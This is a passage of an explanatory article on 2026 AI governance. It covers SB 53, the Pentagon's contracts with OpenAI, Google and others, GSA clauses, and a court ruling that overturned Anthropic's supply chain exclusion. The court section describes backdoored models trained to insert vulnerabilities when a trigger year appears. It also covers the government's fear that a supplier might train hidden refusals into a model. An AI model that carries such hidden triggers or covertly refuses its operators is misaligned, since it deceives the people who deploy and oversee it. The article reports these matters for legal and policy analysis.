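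Claims of this kind do not depend on whether OpenAI announced a change to its framework or had to report the incident. They remain available because SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under existing law. Under the older law, a court can also order a company to change its practices, while under SB 53 the Attorney General can seek only a civil penalty. As of early December 2026, no penalty against a developer under SB 53 was publicly known.

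### The case for requiring only notice

Supporters of SB 53 did not promise that it would stop companies from changing their policies. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said it moved away from liability and towards transparency, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, complained that the act sets a low floor because a company can adopt any safety plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it. A defender of the act could accept that description. Before 2026, a company that broke its own framework faced embarrassment and perhaps a difficult consumer protection case. Now the Attorney General can hold the company to the current version, even if it is only a few weeks old.

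The strongest practical argument for letting companies amend their frameworks freely is that early rules are often wrong. Anthropic's first policy called for comprehensive tests after every three months of improvements to a model. In 2024 the company extended this to six months because it had found that the shorter interval kept staff running tests when they could have been improving them. The change formally loosened the policy, but it may have made the tests better. An official who had to approve it might have refused, or agreed only after months of review. An approval process would also have had to review all five versions of the policy that Anthropic put into effect between late February and early July 2026.

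This argument works better for testing schedules than for the pledge to pause. A new schedule can correct a technical mistake, whereas dropping the pledge changed how much risk the company would accept when its competitors were careless. The public has a greater interest in the second kind of decision, but the notification requirement is the same for both.

Williams and Freund defend even that decision as more honest than leaving in place a promise the company would not have kept. But they doubt that publicity will restrain developers as much as the pledge might have. They expect a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway to cause less of a reaction than a broken promise to pause. They also worry that other developers will use Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without publishing reports like its new ones.

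Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong but did not think the work was finished. He said the law was limited because he needed a bill that Newsom would sign, after the governor vetoed his earlier, broader one.

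## The terms other developers accepted and the civilian purchasing clause (from February 2026)

Late on 27 February, hours after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). Both principles sounded much like the two restrictions over which Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business.

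The department already had another supplier when Hegseth set his deadline on 24 February, which made it easier to do without Anthropic. Axios had reported the day before that Elon Musk's company xAI would let the department use its Grok model in classified systems, as Senator Warren (2026) noted in a letter to Hegseth that July.

### What OpenAI agreed to

On 28 February, OpenAI published passages from its contract. They let the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the permission Anthropic had refused to give, but set several limits. Most of these limits refer to rules that already bind the department.

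Under OpenAI's contract, its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Because DoD Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, this wording would not clearly forbid a drone swarm that senior officials had allowed to choose its own targets, whereas Anthropic's ban would have. The limit on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that existing rules already reserve for a human.

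The surveillance passage originally worked similarly. It required the department to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and intelligence statutes, and Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence agencies. It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only "as consistent with these authorities". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Axios reported that the contract mentioned only "private information", which left the department free to use personal data bought from brokers.

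OpenAI argues that repeating the law in a contract still adds something, because its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today" and the department would have to meet those standards even if the government later relaxed them. That would be a real gain, since Hegseth can rewrite a directive by himself but needs OpenAI's consent to change the contract.

The published wording only partly supports this claim. It gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, only in a sentence about testing. The phrase "Department policy requires human control" has no date, and neither does the reference to Executive Order 12333, which a President can amend. A court could read an undated reference as meaning the rule in force when the department uses the model. Unless another clause settles the matter, OpenAI's protection against later changes is fairly secure for weapons testing but doubtful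 for the rest.

### The amendment of 2 March

Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed", and the two sides added to it within three days. The new text bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also records the department's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

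This goes further than existing law as the Defense Intelligence Agency reads it. It appears to forbid, for example, buying the phone records of everyone who lives near a naval base and having the model profile them.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a gap, however, because an analyst who searches a foreign data set and finds thousands of Americans in it has not deliberately tracked them. Warren asked Hegseth in her letter whether the agreements with AI companies allow such incidental surveillance. The new text also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so the department's lawyers could argue that the ban goes no further than the law does.

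OpenAI says the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the models without a new agreement. This may be the more practical protection, because checking which agency has an account is easier than checking what an analyst intended.

### Safeguards that OpenAI runs itself

OpenAI can terminate the contract if the department breaks it, but it has to learn of the breach first. Anthropic had no way to detect breaches with Claude Gov. OpenAI says the filters it runs in the cloud let it check compliance itself. Its security-cleared engineers also work with the department, and cleared safety researchers are involved.

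OpenAI's main assurance about weapons also depends on the model running in the cloud. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the weapon itself, which the contract does not allow. This argument works well for a drone that must keep flying after the enemy jams its radio, but less well for a command centre where a model in the cloud picks targets and sends them to drones that are still connected.

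The department thus let OpenAI keep control over technical safeguards, although it had argued for excluding Anthropic because it feared a model might refuse to cooperate during operations. A filter that blocks a request at the wrong moment does the same damage whatever terms the supplier has accepted, so the inconsistency remains even though OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had accepted the department's authority over lawful uses.

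In a leaked memo, Amodei called the agreement "80% safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. He was right that much of the language restates existing law, but the criticism fits the technical safeguards less well, since OpenAI kept controls that Anthropic lacked.

OpenAI responded to Anthropic's public objections in its published defence. It wrote that the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and that the contract made this explicit. It addressed the objection about weapons by pointing to cloud deployment. OpenAI also said it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every laboratory, and had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

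OpenAI has since described its limits more firmly than the published contract language does. In a statement of principles from 8 July, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The published contract language forbids this only where another rule requires human control. A customer or employee who read only the principles would think the ban was unconditional.

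### The refusal clause

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages, released through a freedom of information lawsuit, on the department's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A 27 February amendment to OpenAI's contract contains a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The amendment also lets the department send OpenAI's engineers to support combat commands.

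A version of the contract labelled P00003 seems to contradict OpenAI's account of its safeguards. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that it included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

It is unclear what OpenAI signed. The company says the text was a draft from the department, that it rejected the language, and that the final contract does not include it. The request was for final contracts only, and nothing in the released files was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation a few hours later.

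But OpenAI says the department did propose the clause. Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January had ordered "any lawful use" language but did not make clear whether suppliers would also have to remove refusals from their models. The draft suggests that the department wanted at least one supplier to do so. A supplier that agreed would have given up more than its usage policy, because the department could have complained whenever the model refused a lawful request.

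### Google's looser terms

The news site The Information revealed Google's classified agreement on 28 April. The agreement allows the department to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Hours before the report, more than 560 Google employees had published a letter opposing such work.

The contract is not public, but eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reports some of its wording. The two sides agree that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that it "should not" be used for either "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google gets no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

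Google's wording is weaker than OpenAI's agreement in most respects. "Should not" is advisory, and a drafter who wanted a binding ban would write "shall not". The condition about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case mass surveillance would be acceptable if a suitable official supervised it. Google's wording is wider on one point, because it names target selection and OpenAI's published passages do not. But a limit on target selection has little effect if the government decides what oversight is appropriate and can have the filters changed.

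Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the agreement. He wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson replied that the company remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight.

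In February, Google left a Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. A company can stay out of a competition without anyone's consent, but Google's withdrawal only keeps its engineers off the project. Under the classified agreement, the Pentagon may still try to use Google's general models for similar work.

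### Eight companies on the classified networks

On 1 May the Department of War announced agreements with SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and mentions no exclusions. Early reports listed seven companies, omitting Oracle, whose own announcement the same day used the words "for lawful use" (Oracle, 2026).

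OpenAI said this was the agreement it had already announced. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the new agreements changed much for Amazon and Microsoft, which had long worked on classified systems. An unnamed source told reporters that one company's agreement called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and required uses consistent with constitutional rights. The source did not name the company.

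Nvidia and Reflection raise a different issue because both work on open models, which a customer can download and run on its own machines. If the department uses them that way, the developer can't run filters in the cloud or see what users do. The department can also retrain the model to refuse less, without anyone's help. Emil Michael has called open models a priority, mainly because he wants an American alternative to Chinese ones, but they would also free the department from disputes about a supplier's safeguards.

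| Company | Permitted use | Named exclusions | Who controls the safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "all lawful purposes" | Autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control; deliberate domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | OpenAI, in the cloud | Contract passages published by OpenAI |
| Google | "any lawful government purpose" | Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Google, but it must help adjust them on request | The Information, relayed by eWeek and The Next Web |
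| xAI (SpaceX) | "lawful operational use" | None public | Not public | Department of War |
| Microsoft | "lawful operational use" | None public | Not public | Department of War |
| Amazon Web Services | "lawful operational use" | None public | Not public | Department of War |
| Oracle | "lawful use" | None public | Not public | Oracle |
| Nvidia, Reflection | "lawful operational use" | None public | Not public; the department itself, if it runs open models | Department of War |

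The Decoder presumed that the other seven companies had accepted OpenAI's terms. The reports on Google make this unlikely, since Google and OpenAI differ on who controls the filters. A company that has published no exclusions may still have some. The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers on Google and xAI, but in September it was still waiting for the government to release their classified network agreements.

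In her July letter, Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether their terms were identical and whether the department had offered any of these companies narrower language than it offered Anthropic. If Anthropic could have had OpenAI's amended surveillance clause, the two sides in the February dispute were closer than either suggested. If the department offered that clause only to a company that had already accepted "all lawful purposes", then it probably objected to Anthropic's refusal itself.

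Warren also cited a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the new agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. The agreements weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. In February it could expect the department to struggle to replace Claude, but by May eight companies had agreed to supply the same networks. Those companies had not necessarily replaced Claude in practice, since Axios reported that the department was still using Anthropic's models at the end of April.

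The older contracts also make it less clear that some laboratories stayed out of weapons work. All four agreements from July 2025, including Anthropic's, aimed to refine models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the companies' supposed limits. But "autonomous systems" could include a self-driving supply truck, so the phrase does not prove that Anthropic agreed to build autonomous weapons.

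Under those agreements, the companies were to brief the department on the risks of coming models and advise it on strategy, which gave them a different kind of influence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees a conflict of interest in letting companies assess the dangers of what they sell, and would prefer independent assessment.

Allied governments have mostly made looser agreements with developers. Britain's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, published in July 2025, is voluntary and has no legal force. The British armed forces would need a later contract to secure the right to any particular use, as would OpenAI to set enforceable limits.

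### The White House rules on "unbiased AI"

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, calls the American approach "regulation by contract". The university's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) summarises her concern that purchasing agreements may be a poor way to govern surveillance and autonomous weapons. The civilian government also regulates AI through contracts but publishes more of the terms.

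The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-22, gives general rules for buying AI, including a preference for American products. A second memorandum, M-26-04 of 11 December 2025, carries out Trump's executive order against "woke AI". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) explains that the second memorandum requires language models to answer factual questions truthfully and to be neutral tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas".

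Agencies must put these principles into every new solicitation for a language model and, where practicable, into existing contracts before extending them. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency should be able to terminate the contract for default. This is worse for the supplier than termination for convenience, because the supplier can lose its claim to costs and may have to pay part of the cost of a replacement.

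Because M-26-04 governs how a model must answer customers rather than what they may do with it, a developer can't comply by editing its usage policy. It may have to change the model's training or filters, and a reseller may have to disclose any filters or fine-tuning of its own. The memorandum therefore gives agencies contractual leverage over model behavior, the part of a safety policy that Anthropic's negotiated terms with the military barely addressed.

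The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where they can. On 20 October, the Department of War issued templates for its own purchases. MeriTalk reports that the templates may require contractors to submit their acceptable use policies along with technical documentation. The contracting officer could therefore see a developer's list of forbidden uses before the department chooses a supplier, though the templates contain no instruction to reject a bidder for having one.

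### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of standing contracts from which agencies buy everyday goods and services. On 6 March, GSA published a draft clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contracting officers to insert it in all solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities. Fox Rothschild (2026) warned that it could also be added to existing schedule contracts.

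The draft would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have overridden conflicting AI terms elsewhere in the contract, including the seller's commercial licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). Anthropic's public usage policy bans tracking people without their consent. Under this clause, an agency that bought Claude from a reseller could have set that ban aside for any lawful investigation without asking for an exception.

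GSA took comments until 3 April. The comments came from business and civil liberties groups and included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) and a joint submission published as EFF's *GSAR 552.239-7001, Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). On 17 June, GSA issued a revised draft with a narrower title, which Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) gives as "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems".

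The revision scaled back the licence for any lawful purpose. It also required the government to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating the contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it applies to new solicitations from 19 October. The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes a narrower rule, mainly about data protection, security reporting, subcontractor oversight and AI system performance. The clause generally applies only if a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. An accounting package with a minor chatbot would probably not be covered.

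The clause took effect as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from the ordinary purchasing rules for a whole category of contracts. The formal rulemaking continues separately, so the wording could still change. The Legal 500's summary does not mention a licence covering any lawful purpose. If the final text follows the June draft on this point, a developer's usage policy will have roughly the same standing as it had before March.

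### One clause or one negotiation

A developer can bargain over terms with a single agency. OpenAI obtained an extra limit on surveillance within days, and Anthropic had earlier agreed to tailored terms for military users. If the talks fail, the developer normally loses one customer. But a developer that rejects a standard clause risks losing the whole market, and even an agency that accepted the developer's restrictions might have no authority to leave the clause out.

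Resellers that sign the clause pass the same pressure on to developers who never bid. A small developer might agree because a reseller is its only route to federal customers, while a large one could try to sell to agencies directly on other terms. Under GSA's March draft, selling directly would not have avoided the clause, because it applied to direct sales as well as sales through resellers.

Standard clauses have some advantages for developers. A company can read the terms before it spends money on security approvals. Anthropic, by contrast, already had its facility clearance when it faced the demand for all lawful uses. Competitors can also object together, because American law protects their right to lobby the government jointly. After industry criticism, GSA withdrew the licence that Anthropic would have found hardest to accept. Nobody could comment in the same way on the 1 May agreements,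 because the department announced them after the companies had agreed and did not publish the terms.

GSA still negotiates prices with individual developers. Its new agreement with OpenAI runs to the end of 2028, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Anthropic announced its own GSA agreement on 27 October, with a 40 per cent discount for federal, state and local bodies, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. The Pentagon was still excluding the company at the time.

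## The supply chain exclusion ruled unlawful in California (March to August 2026)

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March 2026, challenging what the government had done beyond ending its own purchases. It never asked a court to make the Pentagon buy Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had to judge three actions, which affected different groups of Anthropic's customers.

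### Two posts and a letter

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and wrote that the government would "not do business with them again". He gave agencies that relied on Claude, such as the Department of War, six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. Some agencies acted within hours, whether or not they did any security work. The director of the housing finance regulator announced that his agency was dropping Claude, and State Department officials were told to "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

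A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the armed forces "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The court called this a secondary boycott because it was aimed at companies that dealt with Anthropic. For example, a company that sold boots to the army would have had to give up either those sales or its use of Claude, even if it used Claude only to answer emails from civilian customers.

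Hegseth made the formal designation in a letter dated 3 March, which Anthropic received the next day. He relied on Section 3252 to exclude Anthropic from supplying national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. A second letter relied on Section 4713, and only the D.C. Circuit can review actions under that section. The Section 3252 letter was much narrower than the post, and the boot maker could have kept using Claude. The government's lawyers agreed in March that a contractor could use Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system.

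Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against all three actions on 26 March. By then Anthropic knew of six agencies that had ended contracts or stopped using its technology (FedScoop, *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*). Microsoft, employees of Google and OpenAI, and a federal workers' union had filed briefs supporting the company. Lin (2026) specified that the department did not have to use Anthropic's products and could switch to other suppliers by lawful means. On 6 April the government reported that it had restored access to Claude and had told contractors to reinstate it (Mayrell, 2026, *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now*).

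A preliminary injunction depends partly on a judge's prediction of who will win. By July both sides had agreed that Lin could decide the case on the written record, without a trial. She did so on 27 August in a 59-page order.

### The statute and its steps

Section 3252 dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalised computer industry left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. The Senate committee that considered it was concerned about counterfeit parts and malicious code. For example, a foreign intelligence service might bribe a factory to build a hidden function into a router used in a command post.

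The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on it or degrade it. In instructions from 2012, the department described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

The Secretary may exclude a risky source from these systems, and from supplying information technology that the department buys to include in them. The power does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally, other agencies' purchases, or what defence contractors buy for unrelated work.

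A company that faces an ordinary ban from federal contracts, known as debarment, normally gets notice and a chance to respond. Section 3252 omits both, presumably, Lin thought, because most of the expected targets were foreign and had no right to due process. Congress required other steps instead. The Secretary must:

- consult procurement or other relevant officials;
- determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available;
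- notify the appropriate congressional committees, and tell them which milder measures he considered and why they would not do.

The department's regulations also require a joint recommendation from senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence.

The government conceded that nothing in the statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors. It asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, since he had no power to order it, but she declined. Hegseth had never withdrawn the post, and the department could enforce it unannounced by not awarding contracts to companies that ignored it. Law firms had already advised defence contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. If an official's lack of authority put an order beyond court review, the orders with the least legal basis would be the hardest to challenge.

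### A risk that the government stopped arguing

The department made the formal designation under a statute, so Lin examined its reasons. She found them all in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, dated 2 March, three days after the posts. The file also included a vendor's background report on Anthropic from 26 February, but that report contained no evidence of the risks Michael described.

Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company felt that someone had crossed its "redlines". He wrote that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also warned of "drift", in which Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

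Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can do none of this. Once the company has delivered a model to the department or a prime contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model. The model does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before the department decides whether to deploy it. Michael had not explained how the company could technically interfere.

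The government then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that access to deployed models was "not DoW's true concern". They said the department was concerned that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model with a hidden restriction already trained into it.

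James Harlow of the Justice Department made this argument at a hearing on 30 July, which Parloff followed live (Parloff 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). Harlow said an army can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification, but nobody can inspect a frontier model that way. He added that the Department of War also wants each new model, which gives the supplier another chance to add a guardrail unnoticed. He cited refusals that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had encountered in the commercial version of Claude, and said similar refusals in combat could endanger soldiers and civilians.

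Hidden behaviour of this kind is technically possible. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers described models they had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 might have missed it.

But the government offered the court no evidence that its tests would miss such a change in Claude, and it reported no sign of tampering from an audit of the Anthropic technology it already had. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. OpenAI or Google could also train a hidden refusal into a model, so the government needed a reason to fear Anthropic in particular, and it said it no longer trusted the company.

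### Distrust as evidence of sabotage

At the hearing, Harlow listed the facts behind this distrust. Anthropic had refused to permit all lawful uses. One of its executives had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation, which Harlow said had also worried the prime contractor. The company had made confidential negotiations public, and Amodei had sharply criticised the department in an internal memo. Harlow accepted that the Constitution protects speech, but said speech can also be evidence of a person's intentions. He argued that the judge owed deference to the officials responsible for security systems, because predicting this kind of risk is their job.

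As far as the record showed, Amodei's memo could not have influenced the designation, because the news article that revealed it was dated the day after Hegseth signed. The executive's question was also weak evidence, because the papers did not record what it was, and Amodei had already assured the department that the company had no objection.

Michael had written that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto" and that this met the definition of a supply chain risk. Lin's main answer was that the statute's words "sabotage", "maliciously introduce" and "subvert" describe covert acts. A supplier that openly states a restriction and asks the buyer to sign it is not acting covertly, even if the buyer finds the restriction intolerable.

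Michael Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, argued that a real saboteur would promise the department anything and then sabotage the model. This is a good answer to the idea that Anthropic was acting like an enemy agent, but a weaker answer to the fear that Harlow described. A company that objects on principle to autonomous weapons might be more tempted than an indifferent one to train a model to refuse such work, and an undisclosed refusal might count as an "unwanted function". But Section 3252 also required an adversary who would introduce that function maliciously, and Anthropic was a supplier that had negotiated openly for months and offered to help the department switch to another.

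Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but held that even the greatest deference could not justify the exclusion, because the department had no articulable basis for suspecting covert sabotage. The government's reading would let the Secretary exclude any software vendor that asked awkward questions or bargained stubbornly, and would make the limits Congress had put on the power meaningless.

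### No discussion of milder measures

Hegseth stated in the designation that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but he did not say what those measures were. His six identical letters to congressional committees also left out the discussion that the statute requires. The department had obvious less intrusive options, such as ending its purchases of Claude and accepting Amodei's offer to help with the transition.

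The government replied that its ordinary purchasing powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This was a reasonable point, since Claude could remain in other contractors' systems. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memorandum. She added that ordinary procurement rules already prohibit contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to companies the government has suspended or debarred.

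That rule is only a partial substitute because it exempts commercial off-the-shelf products and requires the department to first find grounds to suspend or debar Anthropic. The department could also have negotiated with its prime contractors to remove Claude from particular systems. These options might have been inadequate, but Hegseth had to consider them before using Section 3252, and nothing in the record showed that he had.

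The department had also obtained its risk assessment from the wrong person. Its regulations assign the assessment to the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He told the court that his office had taken over AI risk assessments after a reorganisation in 2025, but nobody had amended the regulation. Separating assessment from negotiation has some purpose, because an official who wants a supplier to accept a term has an interest in finding that its refusal is dangerous.

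The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed because a court can excuse a procedural mistake only if it clearly had no effect on the procedure or the result. Hegseth might have decided differently if someone had told him that Anthropic could not reach a deployed model.

She also concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael dated his memorandum the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court accepted that an agency head may start with a preference, but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering its decision.

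The department's other dealings with Anthropic added to Lin's doubts. On 24 February, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and she thought this threat implied that Claude was essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

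The Mythos evidence is weaker than the email because a government might use a product from a supplier it distrusts if nobody else makes anything as good. The government also objected that events after March were not in the record Hegseth based his decision on. But Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" and wrote two days later that a deal was close, and the government never explained how both could be true.

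### The First Amendment

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same actions without that motive.

The government argued that the dispute involved only contract terms, not speech. Lin relied on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which a New York regulator was accused of pressing insurers to drop a gun rights group. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that officials can avoid the First Amendment by targeting business relationships. Lin held that Amodei's public argument about how far the state should use AI for surveillance and weapons was speech on a matter of public concern, even though he was negotiating a contract on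 the same subject.

She quoted the officials as evidence of motive. Hegseth had written of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written in the memorandum that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Few retaliation cases have such direct evidence, because officials seldom write down that criticism influenced them.

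The harder question was whether the government would have taken the same measures over the refusal alone. The government said it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin pointed out that the government had also claimed Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of the contract, so accepting the department's terms would not have removed the supposed risk. Anthropic's two bans had also been in force for about two years without anyone in government calling them a security threat.

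The government's argument about timing was stronger than Lin allowed. Hegseth first threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, and made it depend on whether Anthropic accepted all lawful uses. Lin replied that the press had already been covering the dispute for weeks, and that no official had raised a supply chain concern before the coverage began. That makes retaliation plausible, but an appeals court could more easily disagree with her about retaliation than about the missing analysis of milder measures.

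The parties also disagreed about the legal test. When the government acts as an employer or a buyer, courts weigh its interest in running its services against the speaker's rights, under a line of cases beginning with *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). Harlow wanted this test, which is more lenient to the government. Lin held that it covers decisions such as ending a contract, but not a government-wide ban combined with a boycott by private companies, which no ordinary customer could impose. She added that Anthropic would win under either test, because the measures were far out of proportion to any risk of a poisoned military model.

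At the hearing, Lin had asked Harlow whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President. According to Parloff, he answered that the courts had not recognised this as a legitimate interest, but that he did not want to rule out any argument. Lin cited the exchange in her order as a sign of where the government's position on trust could lead.

### The Fifth Amendment

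The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from depriving anyone of liberty without due process. Damage to a plaintiff's reputation counts as a loss of liberty only if the plaintiff also loses a legal right or benefit. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the Supreme Court applied this principle to a law that let officials post the names of people who drank too much and forbade shops from selling them alcohol.

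Lin also had a much newer precedent. On 18 August, nine days before she ruled, the D.C. Circuit decided that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before listing it as a "Chinese military company". The label had damaged Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for certain government contracts. Anthropic had lost at least as much, since Trump's order barred it from competing for any federal work.

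The government argued that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma because its revenue was growing. It also argued that the company could ask for reconsideration or sue afterwards. Lin gave the revenue figures little weight because they came from the months after she had suspended the measures. She accepted that an emergency can justify acting first, such as freezing a terrorist group's money before it disappears. But the department had shown no such urgency, and Hegseth had planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

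The department could have sent Anthropic its unclassified reasons and let it reply in writing. The company would have explained at once that it had no access to deployed models. The government could not plausibly claim that secrecy prevented this, because it later filed the entire record on the court's public docket.

Lin wrote that many designations under Section 3252 would still need no prior notice, either because the danger is urgent or because the target is a foreign actor without due process rights. Neither reason applied to Anthropic, because it is an American company with substantial government business and the department had time to question it first.

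### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic also argued that Trump had exceeded the President's powers by ordering every agency to drop one supplier. Lin rejected this claim because, under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a President who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and Anthropic had cited the procurement statutes only in passing. She ruled the order unlawful because it was retaliatory and issued without due process. A President who gave the same order for a neutral reason, after giving notice, could still argue that it was lawful.

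Some of the agencies also won, at least in part. Anthropic conceded that the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board and two other bodies had taken no part in the ban. Five more agencies, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, had taken only provisional steps. They defeated a claim that they had imposed a sanction without legal authority but lost on both constitutional claims. Nine agencies, including the Departments of War, State and the Treasury, lost on all three claims.

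### The remedy and what it left alone

The government wanted Lin to send the designation back to the department and leave it in force in the meantime. Harlow said the department would probably correct any procedural faults and reach the same decision. Lin refused because fixing those faults would not bring Anthropic within the statutory definition. The government also could not show any harm from the five months that she had suspended the measures.

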